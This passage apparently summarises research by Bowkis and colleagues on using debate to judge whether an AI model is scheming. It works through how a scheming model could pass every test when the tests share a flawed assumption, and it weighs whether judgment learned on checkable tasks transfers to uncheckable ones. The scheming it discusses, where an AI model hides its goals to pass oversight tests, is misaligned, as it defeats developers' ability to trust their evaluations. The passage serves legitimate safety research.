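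Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose a new model has an even chance of scheming, and ten papers each report a different test of it. An honest model always passes, while a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the model passes all ten and the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the papers share a mistaken assumption that would let a scheming model pass every test, the chance that it is scheming is about 9%. A separate debate on each paper could reach the right verdict all ten times and still leave the developers far too confident that the model isn't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing forms of debate don't handle this problem satisfactorily.

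One reply is that AI may learn good judgment from tasks whose answers people can check. Bowkis and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, citing a February 2026 interview. Developers would train models on an ever wider range of tasks, most of them checkable, and the skills would carry over to tasks that people can't check. Human scientists similarly practise on solved problems before they work on open ones. AI agents wouldn't need to be perfect to be useful, since human researchers misjudge indirect evidence too.

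Bowkis and colleagues accept that models already do well at some tasks without clear standards, such as writing. But people can recognise good writing, so developers can train for it directly. They don't think success at writing shows that models will do well where human judgment is unreliable, and they point out that nobody can measure how well skill transfers to a task without some way to assess that task.

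The reply may still be right, and experimenters can test part of it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that finished after a model's training ended. Two debaters could argue about what the early results implied, before a judge who doesn't know how the project turned out. Non-experts could also judge debates on questions that specialists can answer. To test how judges combine evidence, one AI could hide errors in a collection of papers while another looks for them with a person's help. If skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to all of these tests, the case for relying on them would be much stronger. It would still require extrapolating to models more capable than any tested, which might fail in ways that no finished project has recorded.
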